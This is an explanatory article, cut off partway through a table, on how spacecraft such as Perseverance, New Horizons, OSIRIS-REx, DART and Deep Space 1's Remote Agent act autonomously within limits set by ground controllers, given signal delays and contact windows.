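# Onboard autonomy under ground control in planetary rovers and deep-space missions

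## Why can a distant spacecraft not be steered directly from Earth?

Onboard autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Mars rovers use it to drive around rocks, and deep-space probes use it to survive the failure of a part before anyone on Earth knows about it. The people who run a mission, whom engineers call "the ground", keep authority over the spacecraft. They set the goals, delegate certain kinds of decisions to the software, and set limits on those decisions. They can also inspect those limits, overrule the software, or withdraw the delegation and take back control.

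A distant spacecraft cannot be steered directly from Earth because radio signals, though they travel at the speed of light, take too long to cross the distance between planets. A Mars rover usually waits far longer for its next instruction than the signal's travel time, because communication is also limited by antennas, orbits, electrical power and the hours that engineers work.

### Light time

Light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel one way between Earth and a spacecraft. For Mars, NASA's *Space Communications* gives a range of 4 to 24 minutes, depending on the planets' positions. Both figures look slightly high, because the same page puts Mars between 35 million and 250 million miles away, and light covers those distances in about 3.1 and 22.4 minutes. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, by an engineer on the Perseverance rover, gives 3 to 22 minutes, which fits the distances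 better. The difference hardly matters in practice, because with either range, a question sent to Mars at its farthest gets an answer about three quarters of an hour later.

The delay grows with distance. AgentCalc's *Spacecraft Communication Delay Calculator* uses 1.43 billion kilometres as a typical distance to Saturn, which a signal takes 79 minutes to travel one way. NASA puts the Voyager probes more than 11 billion miles from Earth, so a signal takes over 16 hours to reach them.

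Controllers therefore keep two times for every event. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* defines them as the time the event happens at the spacecraft and the time news of it reaches Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, the two were more than 13 minutes apart. Steering by hand fails because of this delay. By the time a picture of a hazard reaches Earth, a moving rover has had more than 13 minutes to drive into it, and a command to stop takes just as long to reach the rover.

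### Contact windows

The examples from here on come mostly from Perseverance, a rover operated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California that landed in Mars's Jezero crater in February 2021. It receives commands from the Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes in California, Australia and Spain. It sends most of its data by short-range radio to orbiters passing overhead, which forward the data to Earth. Deliz, Connell and colleagues note in *COCPIT*, their description of the rover's planning software, that the mission has to negotiate both kinds of contact in advance.

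Missions all over the solar system share the same dishes. Sun, Sholes and colleagues (2024) report in *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* that planners count one sol (a Martian day) each month as lost because antenna maintenance or another mission's launch prevents an uplink. Local terrain can also block communication. Earth once stood so low in Curiosity's sky that a mountain could block the direct link, and JPL's *Earth to Mars* describes how the team mapped the blocked directions to find a time of day when it could send commands.

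Limited data rates add further delay. They depend on distance, antenna size and the power available at either end, so the rover cannot send everything it records in the next pass, and someone has to rank the data. According to Space Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, an account by the person who keeps the team's notes, data needed for upcoming decisions, such as images of a possible drill site, go first.

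The team's working hours also limit direct control. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team usually has at most one chance per sol to send commands. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's afternoon comes about 40 minutes later each day in California. The team worked on Mars time for the first 67 sols, but people cannot keep that schedule for years. On an Earth schedule, the team must sometimes write the next plan before the results of the last one arrive.

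The mission team calls a sol "constrained" when too little data has arrived to plan certain kinds of work safely. Early on, the team could not order a drive on a constrained sol because it did not know exactly where the rover was. Sun and colleagues report that constrained sols made up 18% of the rover's first science campaign, 39% of the second and 42% of the third. The mission also loses time on holidays, when nobody sends a plan, and during solar conjunction, when the Sun is between Earth and Mars and cuts off communication. The first campaign lost 19 sols to conjunction.

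Suppose a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between Earth and a rover, and engineers must approve every metre of a 100-metre drive. Each approval requires a 40-minute round trip, so a hundred of them take 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, not counting the driving itself. A rover moving at 120 metres an hour without stopping would cover the same distance in 50 minutes.

This calculation does not describe a real drive, and the speed it assumes is a little generous. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gave 120 metres an hour as a top speed the rover might reach. Perseverance averaged about 92 metres an hour in fully autonomous driving up to sol 1,265, according to the driving log in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the 100 metres would take 65 minutes. Curiosity has to stop and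 process pictures between short moves, so it covers only 15 to 18 metres an hour, according to JPL's *Mobility*, and would take around six hours.

The conclusion holds at all of these speeds. The 67-hour figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that an antenna is free at both ends around the clock. With one uplink per sol, approving a 100-metre drive one metre at a time would take 100 sols.

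### One planning cycle

So the team sends one or more days' work at once. By then, project managers and the leading scientists have already decided which regions to explore and roughly how long to spend there, and a separate shift keeps a rough plan for the next three to five sols. In the daily cycle, the team fills in the nearest part of that plan.

Work on a new plan starts with the downlink, the return of data from the rover. Analysts compare what the rover did with what the plan expected, assess the state of its parts, and decide whether anything looks wrong enough to need diagnosis. A surprise can displace everything the earlier plan had tentatively scheduled. On the sampling team, this assessment takes two or three hours, and the same person then joins the planning shift. Verma and colleagues explain that the rota keeps an operator with one activity from early planning through commanding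 to results, so that whoever planned it is there to help plan it again if it fails.

The team then chooses the rover's activities. Scientists pick targets from the new images, engineers add the maintenance the rover needs, and rover planners, who command the wheels and the arm, work out where it can drive and what the arm can reach. Everybody edits one shared plan, which includes predictions of the energy and data each activity will use. Deliz and colleagues report that the software lets only people in the right role edit each field, and only at the right phase of the day, which reflects how the team divides its decisions.

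Rover planners and their colleagues then turn the plan into command sequences, which are lists of commands that the rover runs in a fixed order or at fixed times. A complex activity can need thousands of lines. The team runs them through a simulator that contains the rover's flight software to see what they will do. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) cites logs of about 60 simulations per planning day, each taking around 20 seconds.

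AI models on Earth have recently drafted some rover routes. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, for which Anthropic's Claude models proposed the waypoints, the positions a rover must reach along its route. JPL engineers simulated the commands and made minor changes after looking at ground-level images, then sent the commands to Mars.

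Before that can happen, a plan must also comply with the flight rules, which are written constraints that no command may break. One rule protects the lens of a camera on the arm by forbidding the camera to point above the horizon while its dust cover is open. The arm-planning software searches for a movement that keeps the camera pointing down. If it finds none, it adds commands to close the cover and open it again later. The people on shift must follow this rule, which was written long before their shift began.

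To send commands to a Mars rover, engineers list the exact time at which each set must leave Earth. A dish must be pointing at Mars at that time, and engineers must allow for the signal's travel time so that it arrives when the rover has powered up and turned its antenna towards Earth. The team reviews the list and gives it to the mission controller, known as the Ace, who sends all the commands as one bundle.

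By November 2024 the daily planning shift averaged six and a half hours, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). A shorter shift is easier on the staff, and the team can also wait for one more batch of data before it starts planning.

The rover carries out its plan while out of contact with Earth, so nobody can step in to correct a wheel in a rut. The plan therefore has to include limits, such as a maximum tilt and a time by which any drive must end so that the rover does not miss its next radio pass. Within these limits, the rover chooses details such as its exact path. If something serious fails, it can enter safe mode, a protective state in which it waits for instructions. Weekend plans often cover three sols, and during one of them the rover drove 699.9 metres without anyone confirming where each new sol's drive began. The next relay pass returns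 the results, and the cycle starts again.

### Autonomy and authority

A machine can do more by itself without people controlling it less, as Perseverance showed at a sand ripple in Jezero crater. On sol 548 the rover set out on a 200-metre drive and stopped after 20 metres. Its wheels were slipping by 65.5%, meaning that about two thirds of their turning produced no forward motion, and the rover planners had set the limit at 60%. The software measured the slip and halted the drive on its own, but the planners decided that 65.5% was not too much. On sol 551 they allowed 90%, and the rover stopped at another limit, on average slip. On sol 555, after they had adjusted every slip setting, it crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres in all.

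Verma and colleagues rightly present this as an example of experienced drivers handling difficult ground. It also shows how slow progress can be when such judgements are made on Earth, since one ripple took seven sols.

European standards describe this division of labour. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint body of space agencies and industry associations, sets requirements that each mission adapts to its needs. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) defines onboard autonomy as the ability to manage operations "without ground segment intervention for a given period of time". For deep-space missions, it suggests that normal work should be able to continue without contact for ten days plus the longest solar conjunction.

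The same document also gives ground controllers power over this extensive independence. They must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and in normal operation a function they have switched off stays off until they re-enable it. They must also be able to read any value these functions use. When the onboard software cannot handle a failure at one level, it passes the failure up to the next, and the highest level is the ground.

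ECSS (2008), the previous edition, required the ground to be "capable of overriding any on-board autonomous function". The newer requirement to enable and disable functions probably better describes the authority the ground can have at Mars, because an override sent from Earth would arrive too late to stop a decision that the rover makes in seconds. The ground exercises its authority beforehand, by setting limits, and afterwards, by changing them or disabling the function.

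### The four execution levels

ECSS also defines four levels of autonomy for normal operations. Some researchers doubt that autonomy should be ranked in levels, but the levels provide useful terms. The descriptions below come from the standard, with examples added for illustration.

| Level | Description in the standard | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Mission execution under ground control; limited on-board capability for safety issues" | A driver on Earth steers a rover on the Moon from live pictures. |
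| E2 | "Execution of pre-planned, ground-defined, mission operations on-board" | A rover photographs a rock at 13:00 and starts to drive at 13:40, because the stored commands carry those times. |
| E3 | "Execution of adaptive mission operations on-board" | A drive reaches its time limit, so the rover skips the remaining metres and moves on to the next activity. |
| E4 | "Execution of goal-oriented mission operations on-board" | The ground asks for six observations by Friday; the software works out the order and makes a new plan when one fails. |

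E1 depends on distance more than the other levels do. *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars* gives the round-trip signal time to the Moon as only a few seconds, a delay a patient driver can tolerate. At Mars, E1 is not feasible for anything that moves.

Moving from E2 to E3 means triggering activities by events instead of clock times. An E2 plan works well when conditions match the planners' predictions. They often don't, so planners pad every activity with spare time, which is frequently wasted. At E3 the spacecraft reacts to what happens, but people have written each reaction in advance. At E4 the software has to make the plan itself.

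A rover can operate at several autonomy levels in the same afternoon. Until October 2023, Perseverance ran its activities at times set by ground controllers (E2), while its drives reacted to events (E3). Since then, an onboard planner has chosen many of the start times and added optional observations when there is energy to spare. The planner picks only from activities listed by ground controllers, so it probably belongs between E3 and E4.

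## What must a spacecraft decide before an answer from Earth can arrive?

A spacecraft's own software has to deal with anything that could wreck the spacecraft before a radio signal can travel to Earth and back. Most such cases are faults, such as a draining battery or a computer that stops responding, and the spacecraft usually stops work and waits for instructions. A spacecraft that is falling towards Mars or closing on an asteroid cannot wait, so controllers on Earth have to decide beforehand what its software may do during those minutes or hours.

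### Monitors, thresholds and tiers

Fault protection is onboard software that detects faults and responds to them without waiting for the ground. Its designers start from a list of things that can break. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how engineers take each way a part can fail, work out the effect on the part, the spacecraft and the mission, and grade its severity. The design relies heavily on this analysis, so it probably copes best with failures that somebody thought of. (Remote Agent, a NASA experiment of 1999, instead diagnosed faults from a model of the spacecraft.)

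For each fault worth catching, a monitor compares a measurement with a threshold. One bad reading rarely proves there is a fault, because sensors glitch and radiation corrupts data. Many monitors therefore use a persistence counter, which counts consecutive bad readings and resets to zero after a good one. Suppose a monitor reads a tank's temperature once a second, with a limit of 50 °C and a persistence of ten. A single reading of 90 °C won't trigger a response, but ten consecutive readings of 51 °C will.

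NASA's *Fault Protection*, a recommended-practice sheet, describes a common monitor of this kind that guards against short circuits and overloads. The hardware detects when power has stayed below a set value for a set time. The power system then cuts off all non-essential equipment and reports the condition to the command system.

Engineers have to choose both the threshold and the count. A tight threshold with a short count interrupts the mission over harmless noise, but a loose threshold with a long count lets a real short circuit drain the battery while the counter runs.

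The software normally starts with the smallest response that might work. If a heater malfunctions, it might switch the heater off and on again, then change to a spare, then shut down the instrument that the heater keeps warm. It puts the spacecraft into safe mode when these steps fail, or when a fault threatens the whole spacecraft's power, temperature, pointing or communication. These are the onboard levels of the European standard's hierarchy of responses, in which ground control is the top level.

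### Why a spacecraft usually stops and waits

According to NASA's practice sheet, safe mode is meant to protect the hardware and keep the spacecraft able to receive commands and send data, with some exceptions for particular failures. To do this, the software ends the stored command sequence and switches off anything nonessential.

Safe mode is a good default because it doesn't require a diagnosis. The software only has to reach a simple, predictable state, and then people on the ground can spend days finding the cause, using design records and a testbed (a ground copy of the spacecraft). Safe mode also ends the command sequence, because commands written for a healthy spacecraft may harm a damaged one. The mission loses working time, but most missions can tolerate that.

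Safe mode depends on contact with Earth, but contact can also fail. If a receiver fails, no command can get through to switch on the spare, so the spacecraft has a command-loss timer. It counts down from a value that ground controllers set, and every valid command resets it. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault in the spacecraft's own equipment and tries alternatives, such as a second receiver, another antenna or a new orientation towards Earth.

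The timer cannot distinguish a dead receiver from a ground team that has sent nothing, so it must be set longer than the longest silence the team expects, including solar conjunction at Mars. But a longer setting also keeps a spacecraft with a broken receiver out of reach for longer. When ground control lapses, the timer gives the software more freedom to act, but only to restore that control.

### New Horizons before Pluto

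New Horizons, a NASA probe, entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. It was nearly 3 billion miles from Earth, so a message and its reply took 8.8 hours (Sky & Telescope, 2015).

Ground controllers were sending New Horizons a single set of commands for its Pluto flyby, covering 7 to 16 July. The main computer overloaded because it was writing these commands to its permanent memory while compressing stored data, according to the press briefing notes in Lakdawalla (2015), *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. Astronomy's *NASA's New Horizons to return to normal science operations after spacecraft anomaly* reports that the autopilot switched to the backup computer, put the spacecraft into safe mode and ordered the backup computer to contact Earth. In safe mode, the probe keeps its antenna pointed at Earth, according to Science News' *New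 Horizons recovers from overload, is on track for Pluto flyby* (2015).

Controllers lost the signal at about 2 p.m. Eastern time, more than four hours after the switch. They knew the backup computer would need about an hour to start transmitting, so they looked for its signal and found it at 3:15 p.m. Because safe mode is predictable, engineers knew what the spacecraft should be doing even without data from it.

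The cause was a timing flaw in the command sequence, and NASA found no hardware or software fault on board. The fault protection had therefore, in effect, guarded the spacecraft against a mistake by its operators.

Alan Stern, the mission's chief scientist, then gave up all observations until the flyby commands took over on 7 July. Controllers had time for fewer than eight exchanges with the probe between regaining contact and the start of those commands. The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. None of the lost observations was needed for the mission's main goals.

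The same response on 14 July could have ruined the mission, because the probe could not stop at Pluto or turn back. The team had therefore prepared a separate setting for the flyby, called encounter mode, in which the computer restarts after a fault and rejoins the planned timeline. Glen Fountain, the project manager, said this takes about seven minutes. Planners had scheduled every observation needed for the top goals twice, seven minutes apart, so that the mission would still get each result if the computer restarted.

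The same reasoning applies when a probe goes into orbit around a planet. It has to fire its engine at a particular time to slow down, and if it stops the burn to wait for advice, it flies past. Engineers call the command list for such an event a critical sequence. While it runs, fault protection gives priority to finishing the event. It might switch to a spare computer and continue, even after a fault that would have triggered safe mode a day earlier. The danger is that, with some faults, continuing may be worse than stopping.

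### Landing on Mars by map

Perseverance could not stop and wait for instructions during its landing on Mars on 18 February 2021. Radio signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth that day, and the descent through the atmosphere took about seven. By the time anyone on Earth learned that the descent had begun, the rover had already landed or crashed.

Much of the Mars 2020 landing site was dangerous. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) lists cliffs, rocks and dune fields from which the rover could not have escaped. Engineers had mapped these hazards before launch using pictures taken from orbit. To use the map, the lander had to work out where it was, and the design allowed for a position error of 3.2 kilometres when the search began.

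Terrain-relative navigation reduces that error by comparing pictures of the ground with a map during the descent. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) describes the design of the camera and computer that do this. The camera takes about one picture a second, starting at an altitude of up to 4,200 metres. The computer estimates a rough position by matching a few large patches of ground in each of the first three pictures. It then looks for up to 150 small landmarks in each later picture and discards matches that disagree with the rest. Motion sensors keep the estimate up to date between pictures. According to the design figures, the error normally falls to 40 metres within ten seconds.

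A second program, Safe Target Selection, uses this position to pick the safest landing point on the map that the vehicle can reach within its fuel and other limits. The engines then steer the vehicle there.

Johnson gives strict operating limits for the vision system, including a descent speed of 60 to 115 metres a second, a sideways speed below 70, a tilt of less than 45 degrees and a range of permitted Sun angles, because shadows change how the ground looks. If the system failed, the vehicle could still land using the procedure inherited from Curiosity. Engineers described the connection between the vision system and that procedure as one that "does no harm". Landing at Jezero without the vision system would still have been risky.

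The Perseverance rover landed 5 metres from its selected target, and the requirement was to land within 60 metres. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* explains that engineers had divided the 60 metres among errors in choosing the target, knowing the vehicle's position and steering it. The landing left a lot of margin, but one landing cannot show how often the system would do this well.

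People on Earth could not help choose the landing point during the descent, though their judgement about where to land was already built into the hazard map. The vision system worked between 4,200 and 2,000 metres, a stretch that takes 19 to 37 seconds at the permitted speeds. A command took about 11 minutes to arrive, so to affect the choice it had to leave Earth some four minutes before the rover reached the atmosphere. That was the physical limit, and the practical cut-off was probably earlier.

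### Touching an asteroid, or backing away

OSIRIS-REx, a NASA spacecraft, collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020 without landing. In a maneuver called touch-and-go, it lowered an arm to the surface, blew nitrogen at the ground to stir up material, caught some of it and backed away, all within about 16 seconds.

Bennu was far rougher than telescopes had suggested. The mission was designed to deliver the spacecraft to within 25 metres of a chosen point, but Bennu had no hazard-free area that large. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, by Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, gives the largest hazard-free areas a radius of no more than 8 metres. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025), a retrospective by the project manager and the chief scientist, gives a radius of only 4 metres. The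 mission described its chosen site, Nightingale, as 16 metres across, which fits the 8-metre radius.

The original guidance plan relied on a laser altimeter, whose readings would have jumped as the spacecraft passed over boulders. The team therefore replaced it with natural feature tracking, which compares camera images with a stored catalogue of surface features to work out the spacecraft's position and speed.

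According to a timeline in the mission's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), OSIRIS-REx fired its thrusters to leave orbit around the asteroid Bennu 4 hours and 21 minutes before contact. The path down to an altitude of 125 metres was "passively safe", meaning the spacecraft would miss the asteroid if its next burn failed. At that altitude, 22 minutes before contact, it fired its thrusters to head for the surface, and 11 minutes later it fired them again to slow down and match Bennu's rotation. The onboard software had adjusted both burns using its own estimate of the spacecraft's position. The spacecraft then fell freely, at about 10 centimetres a second near the surface.

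The original abort rule was crude. It would have triggered if the spacecraft was heading for a point too far from the centre of the site. For Nightingale, the team sent up a software patch with a finer test, which worked as follows:

1. Natural feature tracking estimated the spacecraft's position and speed from the latest images.
2. The software projected the path down to the surface. This gave a predicted contact point and an uncertainty around it, which the team expected to be less than 1.27 metres at three standard deviations, a margin that nearly all errors should fall within.
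3. It laid the prediction over a hazard map of the site. The spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees on contact, so the map marked every spot where tipping might bring it up against a boulder or a slope, during contact or on the way out.
4. It calculated the probability of touching a marked spot by adding up the part of the prediction that fell on the hazards.
5. At an altitude of 5 metres, it compared this probability with a threshold set by the ground. If the probability was higher, the spacecraft would "wave off", firing its thrusters early to back away. Otherwise it would continue.

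As an illustration, suppose the predicted point is 1 metre from a hazard with a straight edge. If 1.27 metres is three standard deviations, one is about 42 centimetres. The edge is then about 2.4 standard deviations away, and the chance of touching the hazard is about 0.9%. If the prediction moves to half a metre from the edge, the chance rises to about 12%. With a threshold of 5%, the spacecraft would continue in the first case and back away in the second. (The 5% is only for the example.)

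The actual threshold reflected how much risk people would accept. Berry and colleagues, writing before the event, worked back from a total chance of unsafe contact of 0.5% across the whole site, half of what the mission allowed, and left the final figure to be settled shortly before the attempt. A lower threshold protects the spacecraft better but causes more unnecessary retreats. On their maps, some safe ground triggers a wave-off because it lies too close to a hazard, while a few small hazards do not trigger one at all. They calculate success as:

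P(success) = 1 − P(wave-off) − P(unsafe contact)

This test let the mission attempt a site it would otherwise have had to reject. The expected delivery error at Nightingale was about 8 metres at three standard deviations, as large as the safe area. With the test, a bad delivery that could otherwise have broken the spacecraft would most likely have used up one of the three attempts for which it carried nitrogen.

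People still had to choose the site, and they disagreed. Burns and Lauretta put the chance of a wave-off at Nightingale at just under 8%, about ten times the chance at the other finalist, Osprey. Most of the mission's planning board preferred Nightingale, which had more of the fine material that the sampler could take in. A minority preferred Osprey because they had less trust in the models of how much material each site would yield, and expected any touch to collect enough. The two leaders chose Nightingale, and NASA's head of science agreed.

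The OSIRIS-REx mission (2020) scheduled the final commands for 19 October. The last planned human step was the "Go" command, which the team sent at 7:29 the next morning, Colorado time, on the day of the sampling attempt (NASA, 2020). Live commanding was impossible because signals took 18.5 minutes each way, according to the OSIRIS-REx mission's *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (2020).

In principle, a command to stop could still have worked after "Go" if it left Earth at least 18.5 minutes before contact. But the newest data on Earth at that moment would have been 18.5 minutes old, so the ground could respond only to events at least 37 minutes before contact, when the spacecraft had not yet made either of its two final burns. The spacecraft ran its onboard test less than a minute before contact.

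At 5 metres, the spacecraft's calculated risk was below the threshold, so it continued its descent. Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*, report that it touched down within 1 metre of the target, and that the touchdown differed from the software's prediction by 3.5 centimetres and 1.4 seconds. The surface was less predictable, and the sampler sank up to half a metre into it and threw up a huge shower of particles. The team had designed the back-away burn for the worst contact it could model, and the burn worked.

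People took over again afterwards. Images showed that a rock had wedged open a flap on the sampler and that material was escaping, so the team cancelled a planned measurement of the sample's mass and stowed the sample early. Burns and Lauretta explain that the team also had reason to worry about safe mode, because if the spacecraft had entered it with the sampler still outside, it could have turned the sampler towards the Sun and heated the contents. The capsule brought 121.6 grams to Earth in September 2023, about twice the requirement.

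Its release was the only operation of the mission that had to happen at an exact time. People could still make the final decision instead of software, and did so at about 2 a.m., because the spacecraft was close to Earth by then.

Most of the navigation at Bennu was also done on the ground. In *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues count more than 130 burns and over 300 updates to the spacecraft's predicted path, many of them prepared late to use fresh data. At its peak, the navigation team had the equivalent of more than 35 full-time staff. The spacecraft is now flying to the asteroid Apophis as OSIRIS-APEX, and its team hopes to demonstrate more autonomous operations there.

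### Hitting an asteroid on purpose

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) flew into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, on 26 September 2022 to test whether an impact could change an asteroid's path. Dimorphos was only about 11 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took less than 40 seconds each way. But the spacecraft's camera could not distinguish Dimorphos from Didymos until the last couple of hours.

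Navigators on Earth therefore guided DART most of the way. They tracked Didymos, the larger asteroid, in the spacecraft's images for weeks and set a course that would comfortably have hit it. The onboard software, SMART Nav, took over 4 hours and 5 minutes before impact. In *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the handover as a simple switch that fed SMART Nav's commands into the same control software that had carried out burns ordered from Earth.

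The camera took one picture a second. The software kept the pixels above a set brightness, grouped them into blobs and calculated the centre of each blob, which gave a direction to the target. It then estimated how far from the target the spacecraft would pass, and ordered burns based on that distance, its uncertainty, the remaining fuel and the time left.

To keep the software from steering at the wrong object, its designers limited where in each picture it could look for Dimorphos. Chen, Jensenius and colleagues explain in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav* that this search area was at first based on the known relative positions of the two asteroids. Late in the approach, the software set it from its own estimate of where Dimorphos was. This mattered in the final minutes, when shadows on the surface of Dimorphos produced extra blobs in the pictures.

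The spacecraft's aim depended on a steady alignment between its camera and its star tracker, which measures the spacecraft's orientation. During in-flight tests that used more than 100,000 images, engineers found the alignment drifting and returning every 30 minutes, which could have caused the spacecraft to miss its target. It took people to find the cause, a heater that slightly bent the panel holding both instruments as it switched on and off. The engineers changed the software to switch the heater much faster, and the alignment settled.

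On the day, the spacecraft made no burn until the software had locked on to Dimorphos. This sequence had occurred in only about 14% of the simulations, but it was within what the team expected. The spacecraft then fired its thrusters for a total of 28 minutes and 48 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe the team comparing live data with the simulations while the spacecraft steered itself.

Planned human control over DART's steering ended with the switch to SMART Nav. DART had to steer itself mainly because people take too long to work out a course correction. They would have had to notice an error in the pictures, calculate a new burn and check it. The spacecraft also needed time to change course, and its first burn alone lasted more than ten minutes. The signal delay mattered less, since it was short enough that controllers could in principle have sent a command until less than a minute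 before impact.

DART hit Dimorphos about 25 metres from the asteroid's geometric centre but less than 2 metres from the centre of its sunlit part. The software had aimed at the part the camera could see, so most of the 25 metres came from the choice of target rather than poor steering. DART had no equivalent of OSIRIS-REx's wave-off, since its only purpose in those last hours was to hit the asteroid.

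## How did Remote Agent run a spacecraft from goals in 1999?

Remote Agent was a set of onboard programs that planned a spacecraft's work, carried out the plan and diagnosed faults. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed it, and in May 1999 it controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies. Remote Agent drew up its own schedule of activities, while the guidance software of OSIRIS-REx and DART, which flew two decades later, made narrow decisions within a single maneuver that people had laid out.

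Engineers call this goal-based commanding. Operators tell the spacecraft what to achieve, and onboard software works out the detailed commands. This corresponds to E4 on the European scale. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team's own validation report, gives the only two goals on file for the flight. One was to spend an hour a day on orbit determination, working out the spacecraft's position and path. The other was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours; the engine pushes gently for hours or days at a time. A conventional command sequence for the same work would have listed every turn, picture and switch setting with its time.

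A goal also lasts longer than a command. Dorais, Kurien and Rajan, in *Remote Agent Demonstration*, define a goal as a state that the software must maintain for a specified length of time. A command to switch on a heater at noon is finished once the heater is on, but if the goal is to keep the heater on from noon until three and it fails at one, the software has to switch it on again.

### From goals to a plan

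Remote Agent stored its goals in a mission profile, which could in principle cover a whole mission. A program called the mission manager selected the goals for the next stretch, typically a few days, and combined them with the spacecraft's expected state at the start of that stretch. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that it planned in stretches because the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of goals, and because nobody can predict months ahead which equipment will still work.

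The planner/scheduler then turned these goals into a plan made of parallel timelines, with separate ones for the engine, the camera and the spacecraft's attitude (the direction it points). Each timeline consisted of blocks called tokens, which represented activities or states such as "engine thrusting" or "pointing at Earth". Each token's start and end times could move within limits.

A database held the tokens together with the constraints between them. For thrusting, the planner's model of the spacecraft said that:

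- the engine had to be in standby immediately before and immediately after
- the spacecraft had to point steadily in one direction throughout
- the activity used 2,416 watts.

The planner began with a plan that contained little more than the goals and the starting state. It added tokens and constraints until every token's requirements were met. For example, a thrusting token required a pointing token, which might itself require a turn beforehand. When the planner reached a dead end, it undid its most recent choice and tried another, a method called chronological backtracking.

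For example, if the spacecraft has an hour to photograph asteroids, the planner might schedule a turn to asteroid A and some pictures, then a turn to B and more pictures. If the turn to C would end after the hour is up, it removes C and tries D, which is closer to B. If nothing else fits, it leaves out the remaining asteroids, because the planner could reject low-priority goals it could not achieve.

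The flight plans were small, with 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out and 90 to 134 constraints, but each took 50 to 90 minutes to produce using about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor. That was acceptable during a quiet cruise, when Remote Agent could prepare the next plan while carrying out the current one, but much too slow for faults that required a response in seconds.

### Orbit determination, from goal to command

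In the planner's model, the goal of determining the spacecraft's orbit required pictures of "beacon" asteroids, whose known positions let a spacecraft work out its own. The model did not list suitable asteroids, so the planner got them by querying AutoNav, the probe's navigation software.

For each asteroid, the planner scheduled a task called "take optical navigation images", during which the camera had to stay pointed at the asteroid. If the spacecraft would otherwise be pointing elsewhere, the planner added a turn, using the attitude control software's estimate of how long it would take. The planner also made sure that the camera would be on, the engine would not be thrusting, and total power use would stay within what the solar panels could supply.

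The executive, the program that carried out the finished plan, started each task when the plan's conditions allowed and broke it into smaller steps. For the turn, it sent the attitude control software a message to point the spacecraft at the asteroid. For the imaging task, it ordered one picture after another and kept checking that the camera was on.

These commands went to Deep Space 1's conventional flight software, which operated the hardware. Because Remote Agent worked on top of that software, nobody had to rewrite the code that fired a thruster or opened a valve.

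Because the tokens had flexible times, a slow turn did not necessarily invalidate the plan. The executive could start the pictures a little later and shift whatever depended on them. It had to abandon the plan only when a delay used up all the slack.

### Diagnosis from a model

The fourth part, Livingstone, worked out what state the hardware was in. When a fault occurred, it inferred a likely cause from a general description of how the components behave and are connected, rather than relying on a prepared response to each fault. This is called model-based diagnosis.

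Livingstone's model listed each component's possible states, or modes. A power switch could be on, off, tripped into either position, stuck in either position, or "unknown". Livingstone received a copy of every command the executive sent and predicted what the sensors should show afterwards. If the readings did not match, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain all the readings.

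Suppose the executive sends a command to turn the camera on, but the switch's position sensor still reads "off". Either the switch or the sensor may have failed. If a separate sensor shows current flowing to the camera, a working switch and a broken position sensor would explain both readings. If no current is flowing, a stuck switch is more likely. Livingstone could draw such conclusions without a rule for each case or a sensor on every part.

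Its descriptions were deliberately coarse, recording which way a thruster turned the spacecraft but not by how much. Bernard and colleagues argue that such models are easier to build and check, and that they stay valid when engineers learn more about the hardware. The "unknown" mode covered any behaviour that matched none of the listed modes, so Livingstone could conclude that a part had failed even if nobody had foreseen how. However, a diagnosis of "unknown" does not suggest a repair, so it was still useful to anticipate specific failures.

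To find a repair, Livingstone searched the same model for the easiest way to restore the state the executive needed. It might recommend resending a command, resetting a device or switching to another set of thrusters. The executive carried out one step at a time, and Livingstone checked the result. A repair also had to fit with whatever else the spacecraft was doing. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board controlled both the mechanism that aimed the engine and the one that turned the solar panels, so resetting the board to fix the engine would briefly cut off control of the panels.

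If the repair worked, the plan continued. If no repairs were left to try, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that accounted for the broken part. On most missions, engineers design only a few critical sequences to continue after a fault, because the analysis is expensive. The team hoped reusable software would make the same behaviour affordable for the rest of a mission.

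Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection stayed in place as a backup. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower so that it would react first. If Remote Agent failed to fix the problem quickly enough, the ordinary software would shut it down and handle the fault.

### How the ground could command it, and cut it off

Operators could give Remote Agent as much or as little freedom as they liked, by choosing what to send.

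| What the ground sends | Who makes the plan | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|
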